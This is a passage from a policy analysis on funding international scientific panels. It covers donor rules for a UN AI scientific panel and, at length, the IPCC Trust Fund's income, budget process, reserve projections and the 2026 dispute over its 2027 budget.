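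A pledge to the Global Fund would therefore not pay for the Panel's flights or editors. The two could compete for money, since they appeal to the same governments, foundations and companies, and a donor may prefer buying new computers for a poor country to funding a scientific secretariat. They also carry different risks of commercial influence. Mishra and Manger (2025) warn in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* that technology companies could use capacity-building money to gain privileged access to new markets and talent. A company funding the Panel would have more to gain from favourable findings.

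### Steadier funding

Mishra and Manger argue that the Panel and the Dialogue need predictable resources, and that ODET should vet donors using clear, consistent and public criteria. Manger works on AI governance at the foreign ministry of Germany, one of the Panel's donors, but wrote in a personal capacity. The criteria would be most useful if they were in place before a large AI company offers money, because a refusal under an existing rule causes less offence than an improvised one.

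A pool would address both earmarking and unpredictability if donors committed for several years. On the earlier estimate of $929,000 a year, six governments could each pay about $155,000. If one left, the Panel would lose a sixth of its income. The governments could commit until February 2029, when the current Panel members' terms end, though some may prefer to wait for the Assembly's 2027 review.

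The Digital Cooperation Fund could hold this money, since it already has the legal agreements, the accounts and a theme for AI governance. Its weakness is that ODET chairs the fund's committee, makes the final decision in disputes and receives some of the money. Gill chairs the committee himself and also coordinates the Panel's secretariat. Simply pooling the gifts would reduce donors' influence over the Panel but increase ODET's, contrary to the separation that Tucker and colleagues want. An account reserved for the Panel, with its co-chairs approving the yearly spending plan, would avoid this.

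Private donors could still contribute up to a limit, such as a tenth of the total each, but companies whose models the Panel assesses would be barred from giving. Barring them would lose the Panel little funding, because no such company is among its named donors. It would be simpler still for ODET to publish how much the four existing donors gave and on what terms, which it could do without waiting for a vote in the Assembly.

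## How the IPCC is financed

The IPCC pays for its meetings and most of its secretariat from a Trust Fund, which depends on voluntary contributions. In 2025 the fund received 3.8 million Swiss francs (CHF) and spent CHF 6.9 million, so its balance fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million. The IPCC expects to spend more in 2026 and 2027, and projects that the money could run out by the end of 2028. If the 2025 gap recurred every year instead, the balance would last about 4.7 more years. The fund covers only part of the cost of the IPCC's work, because UN agencies, host governments and the authors' employers provide a great deal in kind.

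### The Trust Fund

The IPCC's parent bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), jointly run the Trust Fund under WMO's financial rules, according to an early version of the IPCC's financial procedures. The accounts are in Swiss francs, each worth somewhat more than a US dollar.

Member countries pay no membership fee, and most give no money. *IPCC Trust Fund Programme and Budget* (IPCC, 2025), the budget paper for the panel's October 2025 session, lists the contributions since 1989. In 2024, 26 of the 195 member countries gave money, as did the European Union, UNEP and the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). The United States, France and Norway provided almost half of the CHF 5.3 million contributed that year.

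| Donor | Contributions, 1989 to June 2025 (CHF million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.4 | 30% |
| European Union | 12.6 | 7% |
| UNFCCC | 12.5 | 7% |
| Germany | 12.1 | 7% |
| France | 11.3 | 6% |
| Norway | 9.7 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 7.9 | 4% |
| All others | 57.7 | 33% |
| **Total** | **177.2** | |

Private money has played almost no part. Three foundations have given less than CHF 100,000 between them, and the list includes no companies.

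The IPCC's income varies a lot from year to year. The European Union's recorded contribution was CHF 3.1 million in 2023 and about CHF 40,000 in 2024. Accounting rules exaggerate some of these swings, because the IPCC often records a pledge in full in the year a donor makes it. For example, it recorded all of France's four-year pledge of CHF 4.7 million in 2018.

### Posts and services from WMO and UNEP

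WMO pays the IPCC's secretary, who runs the secretariat, and UNEP pays the deputy secretary. WMO also provides the secretariat's offices in Geneva and some administrative services. China pays for a junior officer on loan to the secretariat.

The IPCC lists this support but does not give its value. At the UN's rate of about $212,000 a year for a mid-level officer, the two senior posts would be worth at least $424,000 a year, and probably more because of their rank.

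WMO has begun to charge for some services it used to provide free. In October 2025 the secretariat proposed charging the Trust Fund an extra CHF 300,000 a year for WMO's administrative support, which would raise that budget line from CHF 150,000 to CHF 450,000. Governments may have settled on less, since the secretariat's later projections use CHF 300,000 a year for that line. WMO also gives cash, but only CHF 125,000 in the first half of 2025, so the change probably costs the fund more than WMO contributes in cash.

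### Technical support units

Each of the three working groups relies on a technical support unit, a small staff that organises author meetings, manages review comments and prepares the reports for publication. A fourth unit serves the task force that writes methods for counting national greenhouse gas emissions. Governments host these units, usually in the home countries of the scientists who lead each group. For the first half of 2025 the IPCC listed these hosts:

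| Group | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Physical science | China, France |
| Impacts and adaptation | Netherlands, Singapore |
| Ways to limit climate change | Germany, Malaysia, United States |
| Emissions inventories | Japan, Pakistan |

Japan's payments are the best guide to what a unit costs, because they go through the IPCC's accounts. Japan paid CHF 990,930 for the inventories unit in 2024, down from CHF 1.38 million in 2019. Since 1989 it has paid about CHF 41 million for the unit, nearly seven times what it has given to the Trust Fund. Ranking donors only by their contributions to the fund therefore greatly understates Japan's support, and probably that of the other hosts too.

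Host countries do not always pay the full cost of their units. The revised 2025 budget included CHF 904,508 for the Malaysian unit, from money that Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States had reserved for it. This lets a middle-income country host a unit it might not otherwise be able to afford, but it makes the unit depend on several foreign governments. The US money came from contributions made in 2023 and 2024.

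### What the Trust Fund leaves out

The fund's accounts also omit most of what governments spend on hosting meetings. In early 2025 China provided the facilities for a plenary session, Japan for an authors' meeting and Spain for two meetings of the inventories task force. Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States supported a centre that stores the data behind the reports. The authors' unpaid time is probably the largest omission.

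The IPCC's budget papers give no total for all this, but the documented parts allow a rough estimate. The current cycle has 664 authors, according to the draft record of the October 2025 session (IPCC, 2026).

| Part | Basis | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Fund spending | Reported for 2025 | CHF 6.9 million |
| Technical support units | Japan's 2024 payment, for four units | CHF 4.0 million |
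| Secretary and deputy secretary | UN rate for mid-level officers | $0.4 million |
| Authors' time | 664 authors, four hours a week, $100 an hour | $13.8 million |

On these figures, the Trust Fund covers between a quarter and a third of the full cost. This estimate depends mainly on the value of the authors' time, which assumes four hours of work a week, the low end of the IPBES range. The table also leaves out reviewers, contributing authors, meeting venues and the civil servants who attend for their governments, so the fund's true share is probably smaller.

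### How governments approve a budget

The secretary drafts the budget and, under the early version of the procedures, must send it to governments at least 60 days before the session that will consider it. A Financial Task Team then reviews income and spending and helps prepare the proposals. Two government representatives chair the team, one from a developed country and one from a developing country or an economy in transition (mostly formerly communist states). Any member government can take part.

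The full membership then decides in a plenary session, considering several years at once. In October 2025 the secretariat asked governments to adopt a revised budget for 2025 and a new one for 2026, and to "note" figures for 2027 and 2028. Noting a figure helps with planning but does not authorise spending.

Governments try to decide by consensus, so a few countries can hold up a budget that almost everyone else accepts. This nearly happened at that session, in Lima. The countries could not agree on when to publish the seventh cycle's main reports, and as a last resort the chair, Jim Skea, proposed adopting only the 2026 budget. They adopted it on the final evening, according to the research institute Climate Analytics (2025).

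An earlier delay caused less trouble because governments had already adopted a provisional budget for 2025. In December 2024 the IPCC (2024) told them that it would use that budget until they met again in February. It evidently did not have that option for 2027.

### What the 2026 budget pays for

The secretariat's proposal, issued five days before the Lima session, gives the most detailed breakdown of the 2026 budget. It totals CHF 12,064,117, though governments may have changed some lines before adopting it.

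| Use | Amount (CHF) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Travel for people from developing countries and economies in transition | 5,468,000 | 45% |
| Secretariat | 3,181,139 | 26% |
| Editing, communication, data, software and other work | 2,024,378 | 17% |
| Other meeting costs | 1,390,600 | 12% |

Editing is one budget item that governments probably cut. The secretariat had asked for CHF 662,690 to edit texts in five languages, but governments decided to focus the remaining work on the sixth cycle's summaries and glossaries.

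The travel money would pay for 1,367 journeys at a standard rate of CHF 4,000 each. Of these, 540 are for authors working on the three main reports and a special report on cities. More than half of the 664 authors come from developing countries, and without this support many of them would have to find the fare themselves or stay at home. Richer countries normally pay for their own participants.

Government delegates also receive help with travel. Each plenary session has a budget of CHF 480,000 for 120 journeys, plus CHF 70,000 a day for running the meeting. A four-day session therefore costs CHF 760,000, and more if arguments run into an extra day. At the Lima session, the secretariat also presented IPCC's *Cost implications of extending additional Trust Fund support* (2025), a paper on bringing more delegates from these countries to the sessions that approve reports. Paying for twice as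 many delegates would add CHF 480,000 per session.

### Why actual spending is lower

The IPCC usually spends much less than governments approve. In 2025 it spent about two-thirds of its revised budget of CHF 10.4 million. For 2026 it expects to spend CHF 8.8 million, or 73 per cent of the proposed amount. The $9 million a year that Inside Climate News reported is therefore closer to actual spending than to the approved total.

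Fewer people travel to IPCC meetings than the budget allows for. The 2026 proposal included 31 funded journeys to each of two meetings of the Bureau, the group of elected scientists who lead the IPCC. Only 18 people received travel help for the February meeting, according to the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026). Attendance at plenaries can be low too. The budget for the Lima plenary allowed for 120 funded journeys, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a service that reports on environmental talks, recorded representatives from only 89 member countries, rich and poor.

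Plans also change during the year. The secretariat moved two workshops and an expert meeting from 2025 to 2026, which shifted CHF 327,600 into the next budget. It has also left a junior post vacant to save money. The budget includes some meetings that may not take place, and a margin of 17 per cent on most travel costs. Some lines still go over budget. By June 2025 the IPCC had spent CHF 77,240 on software for emissions inventories, for which it had budgeted CHF 50,000 for the whole year.

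### How long the reserve would last

*Fundraising for the IPCC Trust Fund* (IPCC, 2026), a paper for the March 2026 session in Bangkok, gives preliminary results for 2025. Spending exceeded contributions by CHF 3.1 million. At that rate, the fund's balance of CHF 14.7 million would last about 4.7 years, until the second half of 2030. With no income, it would cover spending at the 2025 level for about 2.1 years.

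The secretariat treats CHF 5 million of the balance as a reserve for an orderly shutdown of the organisation. That leaves CHF 9.7 million for normal work, which would last just over three years with a yearly shortfall of CHF 3.1 million.

Even that is optimistic, because spending was low in 2025. The main reports require more author meetings in 2026 and 2027, and the secretariat expected spending to rise to CHF 8.8 million and then CHF 9.8 million before falling again. If income stayed at CHF 3.8 million, the balance would drop to CHF 9.7 million at the end of 2026 and CHF 3.7 million a year later. The fund would be empty by the end of 2028, before the cycle ends.

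The secretariat compared this plan with two sets of cuts:

| Spending plan | Spending, 2026–2029 | Result if income stays at CHF 3.8 million a year | Yearly income needed to end 2029 with CHF 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | CHF 32.9 million | Empty by the end of 2028 | CHF 5.8 million |
| Significant cuts | CHF 26.2 million | CHF 3.7 million left at the end of 2029 | CHF 4.1 million |
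| Severe cuts | CHF 17.4 million | CHF 12.5 million left at the end of 2029 | CHF 1.9 million |

The significant cuts would move most meetings online from 2027, except plenary sessions and a few others, such as the last author meeting for each main report. The IPCC would translate only the summaries and glossaries. Under the severe cuts, every meeting would be online, and the IPCC would not edit, translate or print any of the seventh cycle's reports.

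These savings would most hurt the people the travel budget exists to help. Before governments met online in December 2026, more than 30 African countries warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief, for its *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting, that fewer than ten African countries were able to take part. Time zones and a lack of suitable rooms also caused difficulties. Meeting only online could balance the IPCC's budget, but the IPCC would then struggle to claim that all its members had an equal chance to shape the reports.

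### The loss of US money

The United States has given 30 per cent of the fund's contributions since 1989, but its share has changed sharply with its politics:

| Period | US contributions (CHF million) | All contributions (CHF million) | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–2009 | 32.7 | 83.7 | 39% |
| 2010–2016 | 13.7 | 35.7 | 38% |
| 2017–2020 | 1.5 | 27.9 | 5% |
| 2021–2024 | 5.5 | 28.7 | 19% |
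| January–June 2025 | 0 | 1.2 | 0% |

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026), a report on the Bangkok session, describes the IPCC's budget as under significant pressure "following the US withdrawal". Countries belong to the IPCC through membership of the UN or WMO, so the United States had no separate treaty to leave. In practice, withdrawal means it stops taking part and paying, and a later president could reverse both fairly easily.

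Other countries made up for a similar loss in 2017, when the United States gave nothing in the first year of Trump's first term. Total contributions to the fund still rose slightly, from CHF 4.4 million to CHF 4.6 million. Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom each gave at least CHF 260,000 more than in 2016. Pledges from France, Denmark and others then raised the 2018 total to CHF 13.8 million.

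Donors did not step in on that scale in 2025. Contributions fell by about CHF 1.5 million from the year before, close to the CHF 1.4 million that the United States had given in 2024. But the fund's income had already dropped by CHF 3.5 million between 2023 and 2024, mostly because the European Union gave less, while the US contribution rose slightly. If the United States had given as much in 2025 as in 2024, that would have closed a little under half of the 2025 gap, and the IPCC would still have had to draw on its reserve.

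### Raising more money

The secretariat wrote to member countries on 11 July 2025 to ask for larger contributions. About CHF 2.6 million of the year's CHF 3.8 million arrived after June, but the letter may not be the reason, since several large donors had not yet paid by then. The secretariat has also cut staff travel, scheduled some meetings back to back and found outside money for its pavilions at UN climate summits.

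In Bangkok the secretariat asked governments that had never contributed to start, and asked existing donors to give more and to make pledges covering several years. Skea had also argued for multi-year funding in Lima. Such pledges would help the secretariat plan, but they would not raise total income unless donors also gave more each year.

New donors could raise the fund's income substantially if enough of them joined. If each of the 169 countries that gave nothing in 2024 contributed CHF 10,000 a year, the fund would receive an extra CHF 1.7 million, more than the last US contribution. Closing the gap between 2025 income and expected 2026 spending would take about CHF 30,000 from each. But many of these countries are very poor, and some existing donors can offer only token amounts, such as Cambodia, whose latest contribution was CHF 213.

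The IPCC seems to have received more money in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. At the climate talks in Bonn in June, an IPCC representative said it had received only 19 per cent of its approved budget for the year, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. She called this a serious concern. If governments approved roughly the proposed amount, 19 per cent would be CHF 2.3 million, about twice what the fund had received by the end of June 2025. If the fund then received CHF 2.6 million in the second half of the year, as it did in 2025, its income for 2026 would be CHF 4.9 million, which is CHF 3.9 million less than the expected spending.

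The 19 per cent is the latest documented share. In an open letter in November, scientists working on the new reports warned of a funding crunch (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*).

The secretariat has few ways to raise money. The proposed 2026 budget gave CHF 15,800 to "resource mobilization", all for travel. The secretariat can appeal to governments but cannot penalise those that do not pay, and disputes among IPCC members give potential donors a reason to hesitate.

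### The dispute over the 2027 budget

The IPCC nearly shut down in late 2026 even though it still had millions of francs. At the October session in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable for the seventh cycle's three main reports. They also failed to agree on a budget for 2027 onwards, which left the IPCC in a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session.

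The budget and the timetable became linked because the timetable determines which meetings the IPCC must pay for each year. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) pointed out in March that the next budget would need to reflect the expected workload. Some countries then objected to budget proposals that seemed to favour a timetable they opposed.

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028, in time for a UN review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted that deadline. They argue that more time would improve the science and let more countries take part in the reviews. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes one option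 in Addis Ababa that would have scheduled the last two reports for April and July 2029.

Contributing to the fund gives a country no extra votes in this argument. Since 1989 Saudi Arabia has given CHF 16,500, Kenya CHF 27,441, China CHF 285,320 and Russia CHF 300,000, and India is not on the list of donors. These contributions make up less than 0.4 per cent of the total, although China also hosts a technical support unit. Equal standing protects poorer members from the large donors, but it also lets a government that pays little or nothing block the use of other countries' money.

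Without a 2027 budget, the secretariat could not have spent the money it had on daily work, author meetings or plenary sessions, according to Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate quoted by Carbon Brief. Governments met online from 1 December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027 early on 4 December. They put off the timetable until their next session, in Singapore in March.

Accounts of the deal differ. In its press release, the IPCC announced that work could continue on all the planned reports, and Skea praised the "constructive tone" of the talks. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the release "misleading" because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea also called the agreement a "severe compromise". According to early accounts that reached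 Carbon Brief, the agreement lets work continue up to the Singapore session but leaves other important steps undecided.

In the spring, Skea told Inside Climate News that the IPCC should have enough money to complete its reports through 2029, though some worst-case scenarios carried risks, and that he had no "existential angst about it at the moment". By December he called the situation "existential".

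His spring forecast is still plausible. With significant cuts, the IPCC could finish the cycle and keep its CHF 5 million reserve if yearly income rose 8 per cent from its 2025 level. Without cuts, income would have to rise 52 per cent. But governments also have to authorise the spending. If the deal covers only the months up to March, they will have to settle the rest of the 2027 budget in Singapore while still arguing about the timetable.
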